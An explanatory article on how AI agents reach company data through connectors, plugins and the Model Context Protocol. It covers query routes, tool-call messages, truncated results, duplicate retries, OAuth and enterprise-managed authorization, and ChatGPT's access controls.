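# Connecting AI agents to company data through plugins, and reviewing what they produce

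## What connectors and plugins are, and how agents came to produce finished work

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses a step, calls an outside tool to carry it out, uses the result to choose the next step, and stops when the task is complete. In a company, most of these tools give the agent access to systems the company already has, such as shared documents, customer records and the sales database. A connector is the software that links the agent to one of these systems. A plugin is an installable package that combines connectors with written instructions for a kind of work, such as closing the books at the end of the month.

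Connectors and plugins became ordinary office products in 2025 and 2026. Over the same period, agents began to deliver complete reports, spreadsheets and dashboards. Earlier assistants gave answers that a person then turned into finished work.

### One request, followed through

Suppose a sales manager asks a language model, "Why did sales fall last quarter?" *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of an agent for business data, opens with nearly the same question. The model cannot answer on its own because last quarter's sales are in neither its training data nor the conversation. It can list the usual reasons why sales fall, or it can list steps for the manager to follow, such as opening the database, running a query and pasting the figures back. "You become its hands", as Granados (2026) puts it in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, and the model guesses at whatever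 the manager did not paste.

With tools, the software around the model sends it the question and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request containing a tool's name and the inputs it needs. The software passes the call to the connector, which sends it to the company's system, so the model never accesses the database directly. The system returns rows of data or an error message. The software adds that result to the text the model is working from, and the model chooses its next step.

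For the sales question, the agent might start by searching for tables about sales, reading the descriptions of their columns, and asking for totals by quarter. If it found that most of the fall was in one region, it would ask for that region's sales by product. Then it would search the sales team's messages for an explanation and write up what it had found. Much of this work is finding the right data. OpenAI built an agent of this kind for its own staff, who can reach it from ChatGPT through a connector. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*, the company's data platform spans 70,000 datasets, so finding the right table can take a data scientist hours.

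The system on the other end, in this example, is a data warehouse, a central database that gathers records from a company's separate applications for analysis. A warehouse holds the numbers but often doesn't define them. "Sales" can mean orders signed, invoices sent or cash received, before or after returns, and a quarter can follow the calendar or the company's own financial year. A semantic layer is a maintained set of definitions that states what each business measure means and how to compute it. An agent can look up "net sales" there. Without a semantic layer, it has to infer a definition from the names of tables and columns, and may arrive at a reasonable one that nobody in the company uses.

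The connector must also share a format with the AI product that calls it. Developers used to write a separate link for every pairing of product and data source, as Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for the messages between AI applications and the tools and data they use. A software vendor writes one MCP server, a program that offers its system's data and actions to agents, and any application that follows the standard can connect to it. Claude and ChatGPT support MCP, as do programmers' tools such as Visual Studio Code. Since December 2025, the standard has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, under the non-profit Linux Foundation. In *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, McCaffrey (2026) called the July 2026 version the largest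 revision since launch.

An agent that can query a company's data warehouse still needs instructions on how the company wants its quarterly review done. A skill provides them. It is a file of instructions and supporting material for one kind of task, covering details such as which measures to compare, how large a change deserves a comment, and what the finished page should look like.

Anthropic's *Scaling workflows with Claude Cowork at your organization* shows how the parts work together on one finance request. An employee asks Claude to reconcile the December cash account, which means matching the company's ledger against the bank's records. The Finance plugin is already on the employee's account, so Claude loads its reconciliation skill, which gives step-by-step instructions for the matching. The warehouse connector fetches the transactions and the trial balance (the list of account balances).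 Claude compares them, flags the discrepancies and writes a workpaper back to the company's files. This is a vendor's illustration and comes with no error rate, but it does show that a plugin, unlike a search tool, can turn a one-sentence request into an accounting document.

### Names that changed

OpenAI's instructions use different names for the same thing depending on when they were written. In June 2025 ChatGPT gained "connectors" to file stores such as Dropbox, Box and SharePoint, as Thurrott reported. In October 2025 OpenAI launched "apps", which *Introducing apps in ChatGPT* (2025) described as interactive tools that open inside the conversation, such as the design program Canva or the property site Zillow. On December 18, 2025, OpenAI moved connectors into a new app directory and renamed them "apps" too, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. Since then, an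 "app" in ChatGPT can be either an interactive tool, such as a clickable map, or simply a connection to a company's file store.

OpenAI added plugins to Codex, its coding agent, in March 2026, and in July a Plugin Directory replaced the App Directory across ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* now distinguishes apps, which connect ChatGPT to a service, from plugins, which package apps, skills or both into a workflow. Anthropic still uses the older term "connector", and its plugins package skills, MCP connectors, commands and agents as one unit. An OpenAI app that links to Salesforce is therefore the same kind of thing as an Anthropic connector to Salesforce.

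Plugins vary in what they contain. Some contain only skills and don't connect to anything. Others contain little more than a single connector, such as the 66 single-app plugins that OpenAI added to Codex on one day in June 2026. Installing a plugin does not by itself give access to any data. OpenAI explains that in ChatGPT, the plugin and the apps inside it have separate controls, and an employee may still have to sign in to the outside service.

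### From cited answers to finished documents

On October 23, 2025, OpenAI launched company knowledge, a ChatGPT feature that searched a company's connected files and messages. OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* gives "Where did we land on company goals for next year?" as a typical question. Every response came with citations, and the user could see the snippets it drew on and open the originals. While the feature was on, ChatGPT could not search the web or create charts or images. The sales manager would have received a few paragraphs on the bad quarter, with links to the places where colleagues had discussed it, but would still have had to make the chart and slides.

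Anthropic launched Cowork, an agent for office work that grew out of its coding agent Claude Code, on January 12, 2026. At the end of that month it added plugins, with 11 to start, including ones for sales, finance and legal review. In *Customize Cowork with plugins*, the company wrote that the user sets the goal and Claude "delivers finished, professional work". Scott White, Anthropic's head of product for enterprise, told Axios that Claude was going from "a helpful sort of assistant to a full collaborator" (*Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins*).

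On February 24, Anthropic announced plugins for more departments and private marketplaces through which a company can distribute its own plugins, in *Cowork and plugins for teams across the enterprise* (2026). The same release let Claude run an analysis in Excel and build a PowerPoint presentation directly from the results, according to The Decoder's *Claude can now jump between Excel and PowerPoint on its own*. An analyst doing this by hand sees the spreadsheet before making the slides, but Claude can build the slides without anyone looking at the spreadsheet first.

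OpenAI's release notes show a similar progression. In March 2026, ChatGPT's links to Google and Microsoft programs began to allow writing as well as reading, so it could draft an email or create a spreadsheet, but only after an administrator enabled this. On June 2, OpenAI added plugins to Codex for particular roles, including data analytics and investment banking. ChatGPT Work, launched on July 9, is an agent for longer tasks that works across connected apps and files and creates what OpenAI calls "finished documents, spreadsheets, presentations, reports". Anthropic released its templates for finance tasks in May, and OpenAI released its Data agent, which builds shareable dashboards from warehouse data, in September. ChatGPT's company knowledge feature is now a plugin too. OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* still advises users to review the answer and any source links before relying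 on it.

### A count of 177,000 tools

Launch announcements cover what companies sell, but not what people install. The largest body of evidence on that is *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). Merlin Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected public MCP servers from GitHub, where programmers share code, and from Smithery, a registry of such servers. Stein used a language model to filter 73,338 candidates down to 19,388 genuine servers, which together offered 177,436 tools.

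The model then sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse or plan, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending an email. In the sales example, querying the warehouse is perception and posting the finished dashboard is action. To check the sorting, fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

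Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on the two main public repositories of installable JavaScript and Python code. Download figures existed for 3,854 of the servers. By this measure, action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The rise was steeper among servers from registered companies, from 21% to 71%.

Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer, which is quite different from posting entries in an accounting system. Software development and other IT work also outweighed business uses, with 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together had 18% of the tools but only about 5% of the downloads. Payments are a small but fast-growing area. The number of servers with tools that can execute a payment rose from 47 in January 2025 to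 1,578 in February 2026.

These figures are less applicable to a company that connects an agent to its data warehouse than the headline percentages suggest. A download records an installation, not use, and a developer may install a server once and call it ten thousand times, or never. Stein also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a warehouse server has two tools that read and three that write, every installation adds three "actions" to the total, even if the agent only reads. The data also leave out connectors that people add inside a chatbot such as Claude, which is how an office employee gets one. Stein warns that the downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

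As a cross-check, Smithery counts uses of the servers it makes available, including some that run remotely and need no download, and there the share of IT tools was about 80% instead of 90%. The shift towards tools that act looks real, since it appears among servers made by companies as well as those made by hobbyists. But the 65% figure is a share of what developers install, not of agents' calls that change something in a company's systems.

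There are also counts of actual calls, but they leave out different things. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January, and that calls more than doubled in August alone. The foundation, which promotes the protocol, doesn't give the January number or separate calls that read data from calls that take actions. Requests may also have grown more slowly than calls, because one request often leads to several calls. To prepare for a meeting, for example, an agent may check the calendar, search Slack messages, search email, and then read the documents.

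A person used to see each of those steps. The manager who worked out the sales question by hand picked the table, decided whether to count returns, and perhaps noticed that one region's December figures had not come in yet before drawing the chart. Now the manager sees the chart first, and it looks just as clean if the agent used the wrong definition of sales. The manager also can't check a total that an agent computed from forty thousand rows by opening a single source page, as they could with a cited sentence. A manager who sees only the result therefore needs to know what to check before using it.

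## Choosing how the agent reaches the data

Answering the sales manager's question requires two kinds of material. The size of the fall has to be added up from thousands of rows in the data warehouse, while the reason is more likely to be in a message thread or a slide deck. An agent can reach either, but the same route is often not good for both.

There are five main routes. Companies often combine them, for example by putting a gateway in front of a server that runs live queries.

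| Route | Freshness | Speed | Completeness | Stored copies | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live query through a ready-made connector | Current when the question arrives | Depends on the source system | Whatever the source's own search or query returns | Retrieved passages stay in the conversation | Low, since the vendor maintains it |
| Synchronised index | About an hour behind | Fast | Good for finding passages, unsuitable for totals | A second copy of the text, in pieces | Moderate |
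| The company's own MCP server | As current as the data behind it | Depends on the design | The company decides | The company decides | High |
| Gateway in front of many servers | Same as those servers | One extra step per call | Every tool the gateway lets through | Often a log of calls | One more system to run, but fewer connections to manage |
| Operating the application's screen | Current | Slow | Only what the screen shows | Screenshots in the conversation | High, since a new layout can break it |

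### Live queries and synchronised copies

OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes how ChatGPT uses the first two routes. With an ordinary app, ChatGPT retrieves nothing until an employee asks a question. It then runs a small search in the source system, which returns only descriptions of the matching items. ChatGPT filters these by type, size and relevance, and fetches content from the few items it needs. OpenAI keeps no index of the source, so a correction a colleague made a minute ago is available immediately.

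The drawback of a live search is that the source system has to do the work every time. Many systems limit how many requests they accept, and when ChatGPT reaches the limit, it waits and retries at growing intervals. Agents can add a good deal of load. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, said that agents now make nearly 20% of Honeycomb's monthly interactive queries. The results also depend on how well the source's own search function works. If a file store matches only exact words, a search for "sales decline" will miss a memo called "Northern region shortfall".

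A synchronised index is better at finding that memo. OpenAI's sync apps copy the permitted documents in advance, split them into short passages and "embed" each passage by converting it into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a search can find the memo even though it shares no words with the question. After the first full copy, the app checks every hour for added, changed or deleted files.

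An index that updates hourly can give outdated answers. Suppose it updates at 10:00 and the finance team corrects a sales figure in a shared file at 10:05. A manager who asks the agent about the figure at 10:50 gets the old one, with a link to the corrected file. The manager could catch the error by opening the link, but few people will do that when a figure looks right.

The index is also a second copy of the company's text. OpenAI says it doesn't keep full copies of documents, but it does store the extracted passages alongside the index and encrypts both. As of June 2026, the indexes were stored in US data centres by default, and companies that manage their own encryption keys could not yet use sync apps. Either point would rule out this route for some companies.

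Neither kind of document search is suitable for calculating a total, because a search returns the passages that best match the question and can miss many other relevant ones. An agent that totals last quarter's orders from an index of invoices will add up only the invoices the search returned. For the sales question, the agent should use a live query that calculates the total in the warehouse, then search the index for the explanation.

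### One protocol instead of a hundred links

Suppose a company wants each of its five AI applications to reach 20 systems. If every pairing needs its own link, developers have to write 5 × 20 = 100 links. With a shared protocol such as MCP, each application and each system implements the protocol once, which makes 5 + 20 = 25 implementations. A sixth application then takes one more implementation instead of 20 more links. This works because an application can, while running, find out what a server offers. Developers therefore don't have to write calls to particular tools into the application, as Microsoft notes in its documentation for a file connector.

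Vendors write most of these implementations. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that Claude's directory listed more than 950 MCP servers in July. The company that uses them still has to approve each connection, and to test it in each AI application because a server can behave differently between them. A tool can return the same output in more than one form. According to the August roadmap post from the Model Context Protocol (2026), a server's developer can't know which form an application will show to the model.

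A company may write its own MCP server because no vendor offers one or because the vendor's server is too general. A general warehouse server might have a single tool that runs any database query. The company's own server could offer a tool called `query_sales`, which accepts a measure, a period and a region and always applies the company's definition of net sales. The company must host, secure and update that server. OpenAI does not vet custom servers and lets only workspace owners and administrators add them. It also advises companies to treat any data sent to a third-party server as shared externally.

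ChatGPT and Claude run in the cloud, so they normally can't reach a server on a company's private network. The company could open its firewall to incoming connections, but a tunnel avoids that. With OpenAI's tunnel, the company runs a small program inside its network that opens an outgoing connection to OpenAI, and ChatGPT's requests reach the server over that connection. The tunnel only carries the messages, so the server still has to control who can see which data. Anthropic offered similar tunnels as a research preview in July.

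### One exchange, step by step

*Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that covers tool calls, sets out the order of messages between a server and the client, the part of the AI application that communicates with servers. The client first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, description and input format. The input format lists the inputs the tool accepts, their types, and which ones it requires.

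The client gives this list to the model along with the manager's question. The model chooses `query_sales` based on its name and description, and fills in the inputs. The client then sends the request below, which is shortened and has notes on the right.

```
POST /mcp                            ← the server's address
Mcp-Method: tools/call               ← the kind of request
Mcp-Name: query_sales                ← the tool to run
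MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28     ← the version of the standard

{ "id": 2,                           ← links the reply to this request
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "query_sales",
    "arguments": {                   ← the inputs, written by the model
      "measure": "net_sales",
      "period": "2026-Q3",
      "group_by": "region" },
    "_meta": { ... } } }             ← the client's name and abilities
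```

The server checks the inputs, runs the query and returns a total for each region, which the client passes to the model. If the model had asked for "2026-Q5", the server could have returned an error message explaining that a year has four quarters. The specification recommends passing such messages to the model, which can often correct the input and try again. But a request for "gross_sales" would produce no error, because it is a valid request for a different number.

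### Gateways and crowded tool lists

A gateway is a program that stands between the AI applications and a group of MCP servers. Each application connects to one address, and the gateway forwards each call to the right server. Administrators can log calls, limit their number or block a tool in one place. Microsoft offers a gateway in Foundry, its platform for building agents. Tina Schuchman, who leads Foundry's engineering, says in the Model Context Protocol announcement that the gateway's single address brings tools together and centralises governance, identity and monitoring.

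Combining servers can create name clashes, for instance when the customer database and the file store both have a tool called `search`. The specification recommends adding a prefix, which would give `crm.search` and `files.search`. Combining servers also makes the list of tools longer, and the AI application usually sends the whole list to the model with every request.

*MCP in production* (Kearns, 2026) reports GitHub's measurements of its own automated workflows. A server with 40 tools added 10 to 15 kilobytes of definitions to each turn. Removing the unused tools cut 8 to 12 kilobytes per call and did not change how the workflows behaved. In one workflow, which only had to scan changes in local files, the agent called a repository search tool 342 times in a single run. Those calls made up 58% of its tool calls, and the task needed none of them. These figures come from one company's programming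 work, but unnecessary tools can also cause problems with business data. An agent that can choose between `get_sales`, `sales_report` and `revenue_query` may use different ones on different days and get different totals.

Kearns advises giving an agent the fewest tools that will do the job, each with one narrow purpose and a specific description. A gateway can help enforce this. GitHub's gateway, for example, shows an agent only the tools on a permitted list.

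### When the only way in is the screen

Some older applications have no connector and no way to build one. An agent can still operate them the way an employee does. Software takes a screenshot, the model chooses what to click or type, and the software carries out that action and takes another screenshot.

An agent that operates applications through the screen can reach almost anything an employee can open, but this route is the slowest and the easiest to break. To read a long table, the agent has to scroll and read the digits from a series of screenshots, and it can skip a row without producing an error. If the application can export a file, it is safer for the agent to calculate from that file than from figures read off the screen.

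### What changed in July 2026

Before the 2026-07-28 specification, an MCP client usually had to open a session with a remote server and include the session ID in every later request. Operators running several copies of a server had to send each client back to the same copy or let all the copies share session data. The new specification removed sessions. Each request now contains everything the server needs, so any copy can handle it, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate. An operator can meet month-end demand for reports by simply starting more copies.

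Some work still has to continue from one call to the next. To build a report in stages, a server can return a report number from the first call, and the model includes that number in later calls. Kearns warns that knowing the number doesn't prove that a user may open the report, so the server has to check the user's permission on every call.

Another change puts the type of request and the tool's name in headers, which are the short lines above the body of the request in the example. A gateway can use them to direct, count or block calls without reading the body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires servers to reject a request if its headers and body don't match. Without that rule, a request labelled `query_sales` could get past the gateway and then run a tool that deletes records. A server can also have clients copy an input, such as a region, into a header, so that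 a gateway can send European queries to a European server. Passwords and personal data don't belong in headers, because every system that handles the request along the way can read them.

Clients can now save a server's tool list for a period set by the server instead of requesting it repeatedly. In the specification's example, that period is 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless Updates* explains that the server also marks whether the saved copy is safe to share between users. If a developer mistakenly marks one person's results as shareable, other people may receive them.

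Two optional extensions affect what users see. With Tasks, a server can answer a slow request, such as a ten-minute warehouse query, with a task number. The client checks back for the result instead of holding a connection open. MCP Apps lets a server supply an interactive display, such as a sales chart with a menu of regions, which opens inside the conversation in a restricted frame. Clicks in the display go through the same checks as the model's tool calls.

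Servers also have a new way to request missing information. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* gives the example of a design tool that needs the user to choose colours. A sales server might need to know whether "last quarter" means the calendar or financial quarter. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes the old method, in which the original request stayed active while the user answered. Now the server returns a question and ends the exchange. The client collects the answer and resends the original request with the answer attached. Companies can use the same mechanism to get a person's approval for an action.

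These changes break older software, so an operator needs to check which version each client and server supports. In November, the maintainers postponed the next version from December 2026 to March 30, 2027, and they plan to release later versions every six months. The Model Context Protocol roadmap includes a way for servers to notify clients when long tasks finish, a clearer format for results, and "progressive discovery", in which a client retrieves information about tools as it needs it. The roadmap describes these as current thinking, not firm commitments.

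### Results too large for the model

Whatever a tool returns normally goes into the model's context, the limited amount of text it can work with at one time. Servers and AI applications therefore often truncate long results. Suppose 40,000 orders match a query and the server returns the first 1,000 without a warning. The agent adds up those 1,000 and reports a total that looks normal but leaves out the other 39,000 orders.

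The best protection is to have the warehouse calculate the total, so that only one number has to be sent. When the agent needs the rows themselves, the server should also return how many rows matched and how many it sent. MCP lets a tool declare a format for its results, which the server must then follow, so a company that writes its own server can make both counts mandatory.

Large files can fill the model's context whether they are being uploaded or downloaded. FutureSearch's *How to Upload Large Files to an MCP Server* gives the example of a user who wants a tool to process a 10,000-row table, which fills the context if the model has to write it into the tool call. FutureSearch instead has Claude upload the file directly to the server and pass along a 36-character identifier. The file-storage company Box also moves files outside the tool call, using single-use links that expire quickly.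 Box's *Upload and download binary with MCP* says that the feature is off until an administrator enables it.

An extension that the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog described on November 10 would replace such separate methods with a common one. In its main example, a user wants to save a 41-megabyte PDF report to a shared folder:

1. The client sends the server the file's name, type and size, but not the file.
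2. The server checks the user's permission and the available space. If either check fails, it returns an error before anyone has uploaded anything.
3. If the checks pass, the server returns an upload address, and the client sends the file straight there.
4. The client repeats the original tool call, and the server confirms that the file has arrived before saving it to the folder.

The model sees neither the file's contents nor the upload address. Downloads work in much the same way, so an agent could fetch a 200-megabyte table of orders and analyse it with code. The client checks the downloaded file's size against the size the server stated, and checks its digital fingerprint if the server supplied one. It must discard any file that fails either check, which protects against a table that arrives with its last rows missing.

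In the draft, the user approves an upload before the client knows the address, so a malicious server could direct the file somewhere else. The draft recommends that AI applications keep a list of permitted destinations, but its designers have not decided whether to require this. In November the extension was still experimental, though the maintainers expected to finish it before the end of the year.

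### When a retry repeats an action

Suppose an agent asks an accounting server to post a journal entry. The server posts it, but the connection breaks before the confirmation reaches the client. Earlier versions of MCP had a way to resume a broken reply. The July version removed it, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires the client to resend the request as a new one with a new number. The server then receives two valid requests, and the ledger may end up with two entries. The specification instructs servers to treat a broken connection as a cancellation, but this doesn't undo an entry already in the ledger.

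Repeating a sales query only wastes time. Engineers call an operation "idempotent" if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a customer's address is idempotent, but making a payment normally isn't. TinyFish's *The Protocol Learned to Stop and Ask* quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". A March post by Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that servers can label their tools as read-only, destructive or idempotent. These labels are only descriptions, though, and the specification requires clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server.

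The server's developer therefore has to build in protection against duplicates. Each journal entry or payment can carry a unique reference that stays the same when the client retries. The server records each reference it handles, and if one comes in again, it returns the earlier result instead of acting again. The file-transfer draft includes a similar safeguard for tools that would otherwise create duplicate files. Questions from the server need the same care, because the client answers them by sending the original request again. A server that posts half of an entry and then asks which account to use could post that half twice.

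Before letting an agent write to an accounting system, a company can test whether retries create duplicate entries. It can have the agent post an entry to a test ledger, cut the connection just after the server receives the request, let the client retry, and count the entries.

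## Deciding whose permissions the agent uses

When the sales manager's agent calls `query_sales`, the rows it gets back depend on whose permissions it uses. If the manager ran the query in person, the warehouse would apply the limits on the manager's account. An agent can use that account, a shared account or its own identity. The choice affects who might see data they shouldn't and whose name appears in the log.

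### Three ways to log in

An agent that uses an employee's permissions connects through that employee's account. OpenAI's *Using the Data plugin in ChatGPT Work and Codex* explains that the plugin's queries keep the connected account's permissions, including any limits on tables, rows and columns. A manager with access to every region can therefore query data from all of them through the agent, while a sales rep limited to the North can query only that region's data.

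Row limits can also lead to a wrong answer. If the North rep asks for last quarter's total sales, the warehouse leaves out the other regions' rows, usually without an error message. The agent may report the North's total as the company's. This mistake is easier to spot if the tool lists the regions it included.

An agent that uses an employee's permissions can open everything the employee can, and many employees can open more than they realise. For example, someone may have shared a salary file with the whole company years ago. Few people would come across it, but an agent that searches everything it can open may quote from it.

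A service account is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. It suits scheduled reports, which shouldn't stop when one employee leaves. But everyone who can use the agent can get whatever the account can read. Telling the agent to show sales reps only their own region's data is weak protection, because the model has already received the other regions' rows.

An agent can also have its own identity. In Claude Tag, Anthropic gives Claude a separate identity in each Slack channel. Claude presents a short-lived token naming the company and that channel's agent, and a server run by the company decides whether to grant access. The company could let the finance channel's agent read the ledger and limit the sales channel's agent to sales data. But anyone who joins the finance channel can then ask its agent about the ledger.

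| Arrangement | Who may see too much | Name in the source's log | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's own rights | The employee, if old sharing settings are too generous | The employee, often with no sign that an agent ran the query | Questions from individual staff |
| Shared service account | Everyone who can use the agent | The account | Scheduled jobs on data that all users may see |
| Agent's own identity | Everyone who can give the agent tasks | The agent, but not always the person who asked | A team's agent with a narrow job |

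Borrowed rights are the best default for the sales question, because the warehouse already limits what each employee can see. With either of the other two options, the company has to make sure everyone who can use the agent is allowed to see everything it can read. It also has to match the source's log against the AI product's records to find out who asked for what.

### Logging in with OAuth

An employee doesn't have to give the agent a password to lend it their rights. OAuth is a standard that lets an application get limited access to someone's account at another service. The application receives an access token, a digital credential that works only within stated limits. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the steps for a first connection:

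1. The client sends the MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses it and tells the client where to find the login details. It usually also names the scope, or type of access, that the client needs, such as `files:read`.
2. The client looks up the authorization server, which issues tokens for that MCP server, and identifies itself there.
3. The client creates a random secret and opens the login page in the employee's browser. It sends along a digital fingerprint of the secret but keeps the secret itself.
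4. The employee logs in and approves the access on a consent screen.
5. The authorization server sends a one-time code back to the client through the browser.
6. The client returns the code together with the secret. If the secret matches the fingerprint, the authorization server issues an access token. Someone who had stolen only the code would get nothing.
7. The client attaches the token to every request it sends to the MCP server.

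The scope limits what the application can do, and the employee's permissions limit which data it can act on. If an employee can open 200 files, a `files:read` token lets the agent read those 200 files but not change them. If the agent later tries to save a report, the server rejects the request with an error that lists the missing scope, `files:write`. The client can then prompt the employee to approve it.

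Each token works at only one MCP server, which must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass the client's token on to another system. Otherwise, a badly secured calendar server could use an employee's token to query the warehouse. Someone who steals a token can still use it at the server it was meant for, and Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that such requests look legitimate. The manager's name in the warehouse log therefore shows whose token was used but doesn't prove that the manager or the manager's agent used it.

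### One login for many connectors

If all 500 employees of a company connected to all 8 of its MCP servers, they would have to go through 500 × 8 = 4,000 consent screens. When an employee leaves, someone has to revoke that person's connections at each service. The company's identity provider, the service employees log in through, is little help with this. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) point out in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* that an ordinary OAuth connection runs directly between two applications and isn't visible to the identity provider.

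In Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, Bil Harmer, head of security at the database company Supabase, describes a shortcut some companies took. Employees who wanted to use Supabase through Claude had to be owners of the organisation's account, or the company had to give the whole team personal access tokens.

Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an MCP extension that became stable in June 2026, replaces the separate consent screens with a decision by the identity provider:

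1. The employee signs in to the AI application through the identity provider.
2. The application asks the identity provider for access to a particular connector. The identity provider checks the company's policy, such as whether the sales group may use the warehouse from Claude.
3. If the policy allows it, the identity provider issues a signed assertion, a short statement of who the employee is and which application wants access.
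4. The application sends the assertion to the connector's authorization server.
5. That server checks the assertion and returns a limited access token, which the application uses as it would after an ordinary login.

The assertion for the sales manager might look like this, with notes on the right. The format comes from the draft standard by Parecki and colleagues.

```
{ "iss": "https://login.acme.example",      ← the identity provider
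  "sub": "U019488227",                      ← the employee
  "aud": "https://auth.warehouse.example",  ← the server it is meant for
  "client_id": "claude-for-acme",           ← the application
  "scope": "sales.read",                    ← the access requested
  "iat": 1984445100,                        ← time of issue, in seconds
  "exp": 1984445160,                        ← expiry, 60 seconds later
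  "jti": "9e43f81b64a33f20116179" }         ← a number that works only once
```

Anthropic gives connector developers nine checks to run in order. The first is that the assertion comes from the exact identity provider the customer registered. A valid signature isn't enough, because anyone can run an identity provider and sign an assertion containing the sales manager's email address. Later checks cover the signature, the intended recipient, the application, the expiry time and whether someone has already used the assertion.

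The connector's owner can still refuse access after these checks. For example, Atlassian, which makes the Jira and Confluence work-tracking and document tools, decides whether the user is valid and whether to grant less access than the application requested. It also has to match the employee to an Atlassian account, which can be difficult when one system uses an ID number and the other an email address. WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA* (2026) warns that a matching mistake can silently give one person two identities.

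The assertion identifies both the employee and the application, so a connector can record both. The draft also has an optional field for the agent acting on the employee's behalf, but leaves the rules for checking it to later work. If several agents run inside one application, the company needs another way to tell them apart in the log.

When an employee leaves, the identity provider stops issuing assertions for them, but their existing access tokens work until they expire. The draft's example token lasts 24 hours. If the company closed an account at 10:00, a token issued at 9:59 would work until 9:59 the next morning, while a one-hour token would expire at 10:59. Claude can get new tokens without asking the employee to log in again, so a short lifetime doesn't inconvenience the employee.

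The feature became generally available in Claude on August 24, 2026. According to Slack, Okta was then the only identity provider that supported it there. Anthropic is also testing a version in which Claude signs the assertion itself, so a company doesn't need Okta. That assertion confirms that someone belongs to the company's Claude organisation and gives their email address. It doesn't list their groups, so a connector that limits data by department has to look up the person's department in its own records.

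### What goes with the consent screen

As WorkOS notes, employees could also use the consent screen to choose which account to connect, which workspace to use and what access to allow. An administrator now makes those choices for everyone, so an employee who would have connected a calendar but not a message archive may find both connected on the first day.

The screens probably did not give much protection. The Agentic AI Foundation describes "consent fatigue", in which people who see constant requests approve them without reading. An employee who has to get through eight screens on the first morning is unlikely to read the last one carefully. Central control also lets a company stop employees from linking personal accounts to work tools.

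For systems that a company has already approved, it is probably safer for administrators to decide on access centrally than for each employee to decide. But one overly broad scope then applies to everyone in the group. Administrators can start with read-only access and tell employees which systems the agent can read. Some cases may still need the employee's own decision, and a draft at the IETF, the internet standards body, allows for explicit consent even where the agent could get access without asking the employee.

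Enterprise-Managed Authorization controls the connection and its scope, but InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* points out that it doesn't inspect the agent's traffic after the token is issued. If the token allows the agent to post journal entries, the identity provider won't stop it from posting a wrong one.

### Authorization changes in July 2026

The July MCP specification also tightened the ordinary OAuth login. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) counts six changes and notes that they all apply ideas OAuth systems have used for years.

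Two of the changes keep logins at different services apart. An agent with eight connectors may deal with several authorization servers, and a malicious one could trick the client into sending it a login code from another. The client must now record which server it sent the employee to and, if the reply names the server that sent it, check that the two match before using the code. Authorization servers don't yet have to include their names in replies, so the client can't make this check with some older ones. The client also must not reuse its own credentials from one authorization server at another.

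Two more changes address long tasks. When a client requests extra access, it should also request the access it already has. Otherwise, an agent that gets permission to save a report might lose its permission to read the data. The specification also explains how to request refresh tokens, which let a client get new access tokens when a task outlasts the first one. Another change clarifies how a client finds the right authorization server.

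Under the sixth change, clients that register themselves automatically with an authorization server must state whether they are desktop or web applications, because some servers had been rejecting logins from desktop programs. The specification is also phasing out this kind of registration. Instead, an application publishes a description of itself at a web address, which serves as its ID. An administrator can then name the application in a policy. The old method will keep working for at least twelve months.

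Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* lists agent identity, permission for individual requests, delegation and audit as matters the specification still leaves to each company. Tigera sells security software, but its list matches the gaps in the draft's agent field and in Enterprise-Managed Authorization.

### Layers of access in ChatGPT

An employee needs more than a valid login to get an answer. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes several separate controls between the employee and the data, and a request has to pass all of them.

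| Layer | Who controls it | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin installed | Administrator or employee | ChatGPT lacks the plugin's instructions for the task |
| Connector enabled | Administrator | The instructions may work, but ChatGPT can't reach the warehouse |
| Role allowed | Administrator | Colleagues in other roles can use the connector, but the manager can't |
| Action enabled | Administrator | ChatGPT may be able to read data but not change it |
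| Account linked | Employee, or administrator for a shared connection | ChatGPT has no login for the warehouse |
| Table, row and column limits | Whoever manages the warehouse | The connection works, but data are missing from the answer |

After a Microsoft administrator approves access to Outlook for the whole company, a ChatGPT administrator still has to enable each action, and employees may have to link their accounts. When data are missing, OpenAI advises checking whether the linked account can see them in the source itself. Giving the account broader rights to clear an error could expose data to every other tool that uses that account.

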